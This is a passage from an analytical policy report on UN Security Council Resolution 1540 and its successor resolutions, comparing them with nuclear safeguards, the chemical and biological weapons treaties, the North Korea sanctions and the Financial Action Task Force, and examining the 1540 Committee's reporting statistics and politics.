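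For physical protection under paragraph 3(b), the state could require a locked freezer in a room with restricted access, an alarm and an entry log. The duty to secure the material also applies during transport, so the rules need to cover packaging and couriers.

Now suppose a university abroad asks for a sample. Under paragraph 3(d), the laboratory should need an export licence. Before granting it, officials would check that the university exists, has a plausible use for the bacterium and can store it safely. They could also forbid the university to pass the sample on. Under paragraph 3(c), customs officers would have to be able to recognise an unlicensed parcel, and police would have to be able to investigate it. If the parcel changed planes in a third country, that country would need its own controls.

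Finally, the state needs a penalty, such as a fine or a prison term for sending the bacterium abroad without a licence. The resolution expressly requires penalties only for breaches of export control law. But a state must also "enforce" its other measures, so it presumably needs some sanction for a laboratory that loses track of its vials. It could withdraw the laboratory's permit instead of prosecuting anyone.

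A country may have many rules for such laboratories and still not meet these duties. Ahlström notes that the measures states reported under paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b) often served other purposes, such as occupational health or environmental protection, and might not cover everything the resolution requires. Rules on gloves, air filters and waste protect staff and neighbours from accidental infection but may do nothing to stop a member of staff from stealing a vial.

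Two countries could also carry out all of these steps very differently. One might require electronic records, guards and background checks on staff, while the other requires only a padlock and a paper logbook. Both could claim to have "appropriate effective" measures. If a vial disappeared in the second country, other governments would suspect weak security, but they could not point to any text that prohibited relying on a padlock.

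### The successor resolutions

The Council has adopted several more resolutions on the subject since 2004 without changing the three basic duties. These resolutions mostly extended the Committee's mandate, set its tasks and made further requests to states.

Resolution 1977, adopted in April 2011, extended the Committee's mandate by ten years. Earlier extensions were for two years in 2006 and three in 2008, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Bolsters WMD Nonproliferation Body*. The resolution also gave the Committee's Group of Experts formal status, requested a comprehensive review of how states were carrying out their duties, and promoted a trust fund to support the work. It asked the Committee to consider preparing a voluntary technical reference guide for states. Such a guide might have defined "appropriate" and "effective" more precisely, but the Stimson Center reports that the Committee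 never achieved this.

In Resolution 2325, of December 2016, the Council paid more attention to technology, calling upon states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology" when carrying out their duties. It also encouraged them to control access to "intangible transfers of technology", meaning transfers in which no goods cross a border, such as an emailed design. Sending model weights abroad would be a transfer of this kind. This encouragement was not binding, although at least 38 countries already controlled such transfers in 2006, by Ahlström's account. The Council also called upon states without control lists to start developing them, repeating a non-binding request it had first made twelve years earlier.

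In the published text of Resolution 2325, every new decision concerned the Council or its committees, and none added a duty for states. Part of the reason was resistance within the Council. McCully complained that members had blocked a simple proposal for the Committee to offer help on its own initiative, because some considered such an offer an intrusion on sovereignty. The resolution urged the Committee to develop an approach that took account of differences between states, including their ability to make and export related materials. That supports reading "appropriate" in light of a country's circumstances, though the resolution also stressed that implementation should remain comprehensive.

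In November 2022, Resolution 2663 extended the Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records that the resolution again called on states that had never reported to do so, eighteen years after the original deadline. Mexico, which led the drafting, had proposed an annex defining the experts' role but dropped it after Russia objected. The Council instead told the Committee to review its own guidelines on the experts by April 2023. Britain regretted that the new mandate did not go further, including on the financing of proliferation.

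Security Council Report adds that even how to refer to new and emerging technologies was contentious in the review before the vote. Members are due to take up such questions again, because Resolution 2663 requires two more comprehensive reviews, the first before December 2027.

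## Treaties that set standards and send inspectors

Resolution 1540 binds every state, but it does not define "effective" controls or give anyone the right to inspect them. Other regimes for dangerous materials, and one for money laundering, differ from it in which states belong, how precise the rules are, whether outsiders check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

| Regime | Membership | Standard | Outside checking | After a breach |
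|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Vague ("appropriate effective") | A committee reviews reports | The Council may act, subject to the veto |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, with its 2005 Amendment | 138 parties to the Amendment | Precise for international transport, broad for domestic sites | Advisory visits by invitation only | Arbitration or a court case, unless the state has opted out |
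| IAEA safeguards | 191 states with agreements | Precise, in kilograms | Inspectors count and measure | Referral to the Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 parties | General ban, plus lists and tonnages | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 parties | General ban | None | Complaint to the Council |
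| UN sanctions on North Korea | Binding on every UN member, against one target | Itemised bans | Expert panel until April 2024 | The Council may add measures, subject to the veto |
| Financial Action Task Force | More than 200 countries and territories | 40 detailed recommendations | Peer review with site visits | Public listing |

### Guards and fences

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, aims to prevent theft, as does the physical protection duty in Resolution 1540. It originally dealt mainly with peaceful nuclear material travelling between countries, and its rules for that material are precise. An annex sorts the material into three categories by type and weight. The top category starts at two kilograms of plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope).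 When such material is stored during an international journey, the state must keep it under constant surveillance behind a physical barrier with few entrances, and admit only people whose trustworthiness it has checked.

The 2005 Amendment extended the Convention to sabotage and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. These added duties are looser than the exact rules governments had accepted for cargo in transit. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* summarises the main one as a duty to establish "appropriate" physical protection regimes. Parties must also apply twelve general principles, such as matching security to the threat, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The language governments accepted for their own plants is much like that of Resolution 1540.

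The Amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the Convention's parties, which took almost eleven years. When it entered into force in May 2016, 50 parties to the Convention had not joined it. It now has 138 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

The Convention's clearest achievement is in criminal law. Parties must make theft of nuclear material a crime and either prosecute or extradite suspects. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Amendment also criminalises trafficking and sabotage. But under the Convention, no inspectors check physical security. A government can invite an IAEA advisory team and choose whether to publish the team's findings. The Convention also excludes military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium.

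### Counting nuclear material

IAEA safeguards, by contrast, are meant to catch a government that diverts its own nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only on facilities they choose to offer.

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Plant operators record all the material that enters or leaves, and take a physical inventory, usually once a year. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened or moved a container.

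The IAEA sets its targets in "significant quantities", the approximate amount from which somebody could make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2025) told Iran in a letter that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Resolution 1540 contains no standard nearly this precise.

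The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025. It reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field during 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

On those visits, inspectors used to check mainly what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires a state to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force.

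Under the protocol, the IAEA can make the stronger finding that all of a country's nuclear material, including any it might have hidden, remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the IAEA has reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. It also notes that the IAEA cannot reach any conclusion for some states with little nuclear material, because their outdated agreements exempt them from most checks.

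### A balance that does not close

Material accounting rests on one sum:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120.0 kg, receives 60.0 kg and ships 50.0 kg. Its books should show 130.0 kg. If its staff measure only 128.8 kg at the end of the year, inspectors call the 1.2 kg difference "material unaccounted for".

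The gap could arise without any theft of plutonium, because instruments have errors and powder sticks to pipes and the insides of sealed work cabinets. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.6 kg, a plant with no theft would show a gap of 1.2 kg or more, in either direction, about one year in twenty. If the closing stock were 126.0 kg, the gap would be 4.0 kg, which is more than six standard deviations, and measurement error could not plausibly explain it.

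The operator would have to recheck the records, search for residues and measure the stock again. Inspectors would compare the supplier's figures with the plant's, and examine the seals and camera footage. If nobody found an innocent explanation, the IAEA's Director General would report to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can conclude that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material was diverted, and refer the case to the Security Council.

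Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who took 0.5 kg a year would stay within the normal error every year and have 8 kg after sixteen years. Inspectors therefore also add up the differences over time. If the errors are independent from year to year, the standard deviation of the sixteen-year total is 0.6 × √16, or 2.4 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would stand out at more than three standard deviations. But by then the thief would have a significant quantity. A scale that always reads slightly high makes detection even harder, because its errors do not cancel out.

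Missing material is also harder to detect at larger plants. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg a year. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 80 kg, ten times a significant quantity. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its much smaller Tokai plant, about 3 per cent of what the plant had separated since 1977. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kg after correcting for waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the incoming fuel. Inspectors at such plants therefore need seals and cameras to detect losses that accounting would miss.

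The whole method assumes that material removed from one place is missing there, which is true of plutonium but not of model weights.

### When a government stops cooperating

Accounting can expose a false declaration without stopping the programme behind it. In 1992, IAEA samples from North Korea did not match the small amount of plutonium it had declared. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

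In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they once measured. In June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, after the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed possible undeclared material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so later that month. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities.

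Inspectors had still not returned to the damaged sites a year later. The IAEA could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to a confidential report quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). The agency stopped all verification under the agreement after a second round of fighting began in late February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group drawing on the same round of reporting.

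In a February 2026 reply quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran said that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The European Union answers that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The EU is probably right about the law, but a legal right of access does not get inspectors into a bombed tunnel if the government refuses. Other states may also come to share Iran's concern that inspections could expose them to attack.

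### Lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with lists of specific chemicals. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use its toxicity to kill or harm people, whether or not it is listed. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that a toxin used this way would count as a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

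The lists, called schedules, determine who has to report and who receives inspectors. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, including several weapon ingredients. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must report this to its government. Many factories that make unlisted organic chemicals also have to report, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

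Each government passes the information on in a yearly declaration, as described in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In Britain an energy ministry collects the data, issues licences and handles inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The inspectors then check a sample of sites. In 2025 they made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at factories that make unlisted chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 but warned in March that rising costs and worsening security might stop it from completing them all. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) gives the Convention's membership as 193 states, so most members received no industry inspection in 2025, though many of them have little chemical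 industry to inspect.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To check an undeclared site, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The accused state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. This is the strongest inspection power written into any of these treaties, but no government used it in the Convention's first 25 years. A false accusation would embarrass the state that made it, and the accused state could retaliate with its own request. The power may have deterred some cheating, but that is hard to measure.

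The OPCW's staff also need a mandate from governments to open investigations themselves. The Director-General said that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. In 2018 members gave the organisation a standing mandate to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, but not elsewhere. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the Convention forbids. It asked members to support an OPCW investigation into who was responsible.

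### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspectors soon suspected that its declaration was incomplete. They eventually identified 26 unresolved issues, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including the right to vote.

The inspectors were right, but they could confirm much of it only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the old programme, and OPCW teams visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026. In June 2026 the new government added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the original declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)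 reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs in August.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the inspectors' visit, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day, Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found pieces at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

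Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June 2026, and SNHR notes that Syria had not fully met the original conditions for recovering its rights. Members restored them anyway, and Britain welcomed the decision in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Restoring the rights was reasonable, because the suspension had targeted a government that no longer existed. But Syria regained them because of a revolution, after the suspension had failed to persuade Assad to disclose his weapons.

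Inspections also depend on funding that members can withhold. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid amount would account for about two thirds of the shortfall. The organisation has used up an €8 million reserve and is pausing operational activities in December, which could delay the work in Syria.

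Despite these problems, the Convention has achieved more disarmament than any other treaty discussed here. Inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared when they joined, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Like the chemical treaty, it bans agents according to their purpose, so it covers organisms discovered or engineered after it was written. But it has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors. A small support unit in Geneva serves nearly 190 members.

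The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned of its scale mainly from defectors, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets and biodefence work without reliably detecting violations.

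The American objection is partly sound. Counting stocks of organisms reveals little because they multiply, a laboratory can destroy a culture quickly, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. But declarations and visits could have made a programme the size of the Soviet one much harder to conceal. Without them, members rely on yearly information exchanges, which many skip.

A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in October 2022, asking for an investigation into its claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The evidence probably justified that outcome, but the United States could have vetoed an investigation whatever the evidence. Still, the treaty helped make biological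 weapons disreputable, and no government today openly claims a right to them.

### Sanctions and a vetoed panel

The Council can also put pressure on a single country. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Council banned trade in weapons and related goods with the country, and by the end of 2017 it had added coal, textiles, seafood and most oil. Compliance with these bans is much easier to judge than compliance with a requirement to take "appropriate effective" measures, because it depends on facts such as whether a ship unloaded North Korean coal.

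From 2009, a panel that grew to eight experts checked how well the bans worked. It used satellite images, shipping records and information from governments to trace tankers that transferred oil at sea and companies that hid North Korean owners. It named the ships, companies and countries involved. In its last report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency firms, worth about $3 billion.

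The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen Council members voted for it and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions themselves needed an end date. Other governments pointed out that the panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority, and governments that dislike its findings can dismiss it as partisan.

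The sanctions are still in force because they have no end date, and any permanent member could veto lifting them. The design of the mandate therefore matters a great deal. Under the procedure the Council adopted for Iran in 2015, if a party to that year's nuclear agreement complained of a serious breach, the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and no permanent member could stop it with a veto. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA Board treats the old resolutions as back in effect, though Russia and China dispute this.

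North Korea's recorded exports collapsed after 2017, so the bans had an economic effect, but they did not stop its nuclear programme. Most of its trade is with China, and enforcement depends heavily on Chinese customs officers and banks.

### A public list that banks read

Seven large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot order a state to do anything. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify their customers and how governments freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions, including sanctions over weapons programmes.

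Experts from other governments review each country. They grade its laws against the 40 recommendations, visit the country, and grade its results separately under eleven headings, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. A country can therefore score well on its laws but poorly on its results. No other regime in the table tries so directly to measure whether national laws are "effective".

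A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, it can be put on a public "grey list" with a plan of action and deadlines. The worst cases go on a "black list", which can include a call for financial countermeasures. Banks and investors add to the pressure by doing less business with listed countries. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

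Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government completed 34 action items, which included passing new laws and prosecuting the leaders of banned armed groups. Pakistan had objected to Council legislation in 2004, but it changed its laws under pressure from a body that has no legal authority over it and of which it is not a full member.

The approach has been better at producing laws than results. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that many still did little to apply them. Some governments have used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities and political opponents. Pressure is also uneven. In 2016 the United States received the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never been on either list. Listing also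 has little effect on a government already cut off from foreign banks, such as North Korea's, against which the Task Force has called for countermeasures since 2011.

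## Reporting and enforcement under Resolution 1540

The 1540 Committee records the measures it finds in governments' reports but, unlike the Financial Action Task Force, does not grade states. The resulting figures are easy to misread, because a state that files a report may lack the necessary laws, may not enforce the laws it has, or may enforce them and still fail to keep dangerous materials from those who seek them.

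A foreign ministry could describe its country's permit rules for anthrax to the 1540 Committee even if no inspector had ever visited the laboratory that stores it. Inspectors could visit every month and still miss a theft. A small country might also guard its few sensitive items well and never send a report. A duty to guard model weights could likewise fail at reporting, inspection or security, so readers of the 1540 record need to identify which of these each figure measures.

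### Reports, plans and contacts

By April 2016, 176 of the UN's 193 members had sent the first report that the Council requested in 2004, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). The United Nations recorded in March 2022 that Mozambique's report had brought the number to 185. It was still 185 in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, and in March 2026. None of the last eight states had therefore sent a first report in the more than three years since the Council appealed to them in November 2022.

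Lack of staff probably explains more of these gaps than defiance does. Of the 17 states that had not reported in 2016, 13 were African. The Stimson Center notes that countries with less capacity struggle to decide which laws and reports to tackle first, because treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups make overlapping demands on them.

Many of the reports are old. Governments had sent 430 by April 2016, but 331 dated from 2004 to 2008, and 63 states had reported only once. The total reached 538 by early 2024, an average of fewer than three per state in twenty years. These figures only count the reports filed. A report from 2004 may describe a law that has since changed, and the reports vary a good deal in how much they contain.

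States can also submit voluntary action plans. In August 2025 the United Nations put the number of states with plans at 48, though the figure may count plans rather than states, since some states have submitted more than one. In 2016 the Committee counted 25 plans from 23 countries. A plan is weaker evidence than a law that dangerous materials are physically secure, because it describes measures the government has yet to take.

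By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point, an official or office that handles questions about the resolution. That number may overstate how many contact points work well in practice. In 2020 the Committee had contact points on record for 123 states. A survey that the Stimson Center published in 2022 reached 105 of them and received 34 replies. Many of those who answered had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role. The sample is small, and officials who answer surveys are probably more engaged than those who do not, so the problem may have been worse than the replies suggest. The lists have since improved. In August 2025 the Committee's chair reported that nine states had named a contact for the first time and 42 had made or updated appointments.

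### What an "X" records

The Committee turns this paperwork into a table for each state, called a matrix. Each field covers one element of the state's duties, such as a ban on making biological weapons or a penalty for breaking that ban. The Group of Experts fills in the fields, mainly from the state's own reports. Because governments rarely report, the experts have increasingly had to rely on official information that is public or that governments have given to other international organisations. A working group of the Committee checks the draft, the state comments on it, and the Committee approves it. The Committee can publish the matrix only with the state's consent.

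The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains the entries. An "X" means the Committee and its experts have found evidence of a relevant measure. A question mark means the evidence may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" marks a field that does not apply, because the state has stated in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities. A blank means there is too little information for any entry, so it does not prove that the state has no law.

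An "X" does not prove that a law is adequate, either. A country that relies on a padlock and a paper logbook could earn the same "X" for physical protection as one that requires guards and background checks. The Committee itself cautions that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". But its 2016 review called the recorded measures an important means of measuring progress, and converted them into percentages that it called implementation rates. The "74 per cent implementation rate" it reported for bans on chemical weapons means that the experts had found something relevant for 74 per cent of the fields, but a reader could easily take it to mean that states were meeting 74 per cent of their duties.

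The review also counts "enforcement" separately from law, but an enforcement entry mostly records that penalties or enforcement powers exist. A country can have an entry for a prison sentence that no court has ever imposed. The count therefore mainly reflects what laws exist and, to a small extent, the means of enforcing them. It doesn't measure how often countries enforce those laws or whether materials are safe.

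### What the Committee counted in 2016

The 2016 review, which gives the most detailed breakdown, found 30,632 of a possible 64,076 measures on record, or 48 per cent. The table shows the percentage for each duty and type of weapon.

| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on non-State actors (paragraph 2) | 61 | 74 | 62 | 66 |
| Accounting, security and physical protection (3(a) and 3(b)) | 53 | 40 | 27 | 42 |
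| Border and export controls (3(c) and 3(d)) | 44 | 44 | 40 | 43 |
| All three | 51 | 50 | 42 | 48 |

States had done best at passing criminal prohibitions, which cost little, and much less well at securing materials and policing trade, which require trained staff and equipment. But the missing 52 per cent overstates the shortfall. The total of 64,076 is exactly 332 fields for each of 193 states, so the Committee counted every field for every country, including fields on nuclear material for countries that have none. The review acknowledges that the records don't account for a state's industry or its role in trade, and suggests that including these might give a better picture.

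In each cell below, the first number is how many states have a law on record, and the second is how many have an enforcement measure.

| Measure | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Ban on possession | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
| Ban on financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Accounting for materials in storage | 178 / 106 | 106 / 102 | 50 / 46 |
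| Physical protection of materials | 94 / 83 | 55 / 52 | 50 / 44 |

Twelve years after the Council ordered every state to outlaw private possession of biological weapons, the experts could find such a law in only 116 states. Counter-terrorism laws often did not meet this requirement because they usually apply only to people with a terrorist purpose.

The high figure for nuclear accounting comes mostly from safeguards agreements with the IAEA. A country with no reactor can have such an agreement and get credit for accounting, which helps explain why 178 states had a legal basis for it but only 106 had any means of enforcement on record. The review also found that regions with less nuclear energy had fewer measures for securing nuclear materials, which is less of a concern because they have less to secure.

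The same excuse does not work well for biology, because hospitals, veterinary laboratories and universities in most countries handle dangerous microbes. Yet only 50 states had a law on the physical protection of biological materials, and the Committee called for urgent action. Outside help also differs by field. The 1540 Committee's chair said in May 2016 that the international instruments and organisations for the three fields had "a sharply different character". The IAEA and the OPCW have staff who can help governments write and apply rules, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit.

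At least 176 states had some law on border controls for each type of material, but fewer had the more specialised trade rules that the resolution requires. Export licensing rules covered nuclear items in 114 states, chemical items in 112 and biological items in 83. Only 77 states had controls on end users, and at most 41 regulated the transport services used in the trade. Around 70 included technology as well as goods on their control lists. Technology controls matter for software and designs, which can leave a country without passing through customs.

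Regional differences were widest in border and export controls. Western European and similar states had 90 per cent of the possible measures on record, and African states had 18 per cent. Strict controls in some states do not make up for gaps elsewhere, because smugglers can choose their route.

### How much was progress

The average state had 93 measures on record in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of measures grew by nearly a fifth, and the share of possible measures on record rose by seven percentage points, from about 41 to 48 per cent. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) incorrectly describes this change as an increase of seven per cent.

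Some of this growth came from changes to the records rather than new laws. The experts added laws that predated 2010 but were missing from the earlier matrices, and removed entries after reading some laws more strictly. The recorded number of states with a law on accounting for biological materials in production and use fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016, although there is no sign that ten governments had repealed their laws. The review does not separate new laws from older ones added late, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from new legislation.

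Legislation written for other purposes accounts for some of the rest. The number of states with measures against financing illicit trade in nuclear materials rose from 33 to 109 in five years. Most of these measures were laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, and many of the countries were trying to follow the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations.

The 1540 Committee completed another comprehensive review in 2022, its chair reported the following March. The review was due before the Committee's mandate expired in April 2021, but the Security Council had to extend the mandate while the work continued. Totals from this review and the previous one are hard to compare because the Committee approved a new matrix with fewer fields in 2017. The Committee described full implementation as a long-term task in 2016, and its chair used the same words in August 2025.

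Southeast Asia, which has some of the world's busiest ports, gives a rough idea of the pace since then. By March 2026, almost 22 years after export controls became a binding duty, six of ASEAN's eleven members had passed export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

### One objection is enough

The Committee consists of all fifteen Council members. A proposal from its experts goes ahead only if no member objects, according to Security Council Report. Any member can therefore block the experts' work, including those with no veto in the Council.

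The experts also may not approach a government unprompted, and the Stimson Center adds that they may not directly suggest how a particular state should carry out the resolution. As a result, the Committee has no structured method for identifying a country's greatest risks. A government's priorities depend on what it already cares about and where it can easily get help. For example, a country with a badly guarded collection of microbes might ask for radiation scanners at its ports because a donor is offering them.

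Outside reviews also require a state's invitation. In August 2017, officials from Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met in Dushanbe to review each other's measures. Peer reviews like this can reveal weaknesses that a matrix misses, but the governments with the most to hide probably don't volunteer.

A state seeking assistance describes what it needs, and the Committee looks for a government or organisation willing to provide it. The Committee received 14 requests in the five years before the 2016 review. In August 2025 its chair reported 33 requests from 24 states. These figures cover only governments that knew what to ask for, and they do not show how many requests led to new laws or better physical security. The 2016 review acknowledged that the Committee was poorly equipped to meet requests that needed dedicated funding.

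This arrangement has stalled repeatedly. In March 2023 the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the adoption of a programme of work "after two years of stalemate" and asked for quicker decisions on the experts' tasks. By August 2025 the Committee had again failed to agree on a programme for the year. Britain complained that some members' objections were keeping the experts away from events. The United States accused Russia of blocking their attendance at conferences, particularly those that Western countries sponsored or that covered subjects such as synthesising pathogens. It also accused China of preventing agreement on the programme by spreading false claims about the effect of export controls on trade. China rejected the accusation.

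The Committee had no chair on 16 March 2026, so the United States, as the Council's president for that month, gave the Committee's annual briefing to the Council. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. Council members were still negotiating who would lead all of their subsidiary bodies, so Russia was not solely responsible for the missing chair. Some work continued. Britain, as vice-chair, submitted a programme for February 2026 to January 2027, and nobody objected. The Committee had taken part in 26 outreach events, and in late April its experts attended a workshop in Costa Rica, where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national plan.

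In December 2025 the Committee agreed on how to conduct the 2027 comprehensive review, and it has begun updating the matrices. It invited governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. South Korea had already questioned whether the 2017 matrix still suited current science and technology. Changing the matrix could make the review more useful, but would also make it harder to tell whether states had improved since 2022.

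The Committee has also produced a technical guide on export controls, the first result of a request the Council made in 2011. The guide gives governments a clearer idea of what good controls look like, but it is voluntary, so it does not settle what the resolution's "appropriate effective" standard requires. It may still help in an argument with a government that has almost no controls, because officials can no longer say that the Committee has offered no guidance.

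### Assessment and assistance

Governments that want a more active Committee mostly ask for its experts to have more freedom. The United States would like Committee members to supervise the experts less, and Britain wants the experts to attend events on particular regions and subjects. These changes would help the Committee learn more about conditions in each country, but they are much weaker than the Financial Action Task Force's practice of grading countries.

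Russia wants the experts to work under the Committee's strict direction. In August 2025 its delegate told the Council that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs, and that giving the Committee control and oversight functions was unacceptable. He also objected to bringing in topics such as digital development and information security. China stresses every country's right to peaceful technology and wants restrictions on developing countries lifted. Pakistan warned that export control groups must not become cartels, and proposed a UN working group, open to all states, to examine refusals to supply technology.

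Some of this caution is reasonable. A body that includes the main suppliers of sensitive technology could easily favour friendly governments if it began judging their customers. A government that had reported its own weaknesses would regret doing so if they appeared in a public ranking. But the caution also protects governments that have done nothing, and Russia has objected to much more than grading. According to the United States, Russia opposed an expert's attendance at a forum on carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention, the field in which the 2016 figures are worst.

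Defenders of the cooperative design can point to the states that take part. In 2004 India told the Council that it would not accept norms prescribed from outside. But in February 2026 it hosted a course with UNODA on the resolution and trade controls, the second in an annual series, for over 20 officials from nine countries in Asia and Africa. The Committee has also received 185 first reports, and it might have received fewer if it had started by accusing governments.

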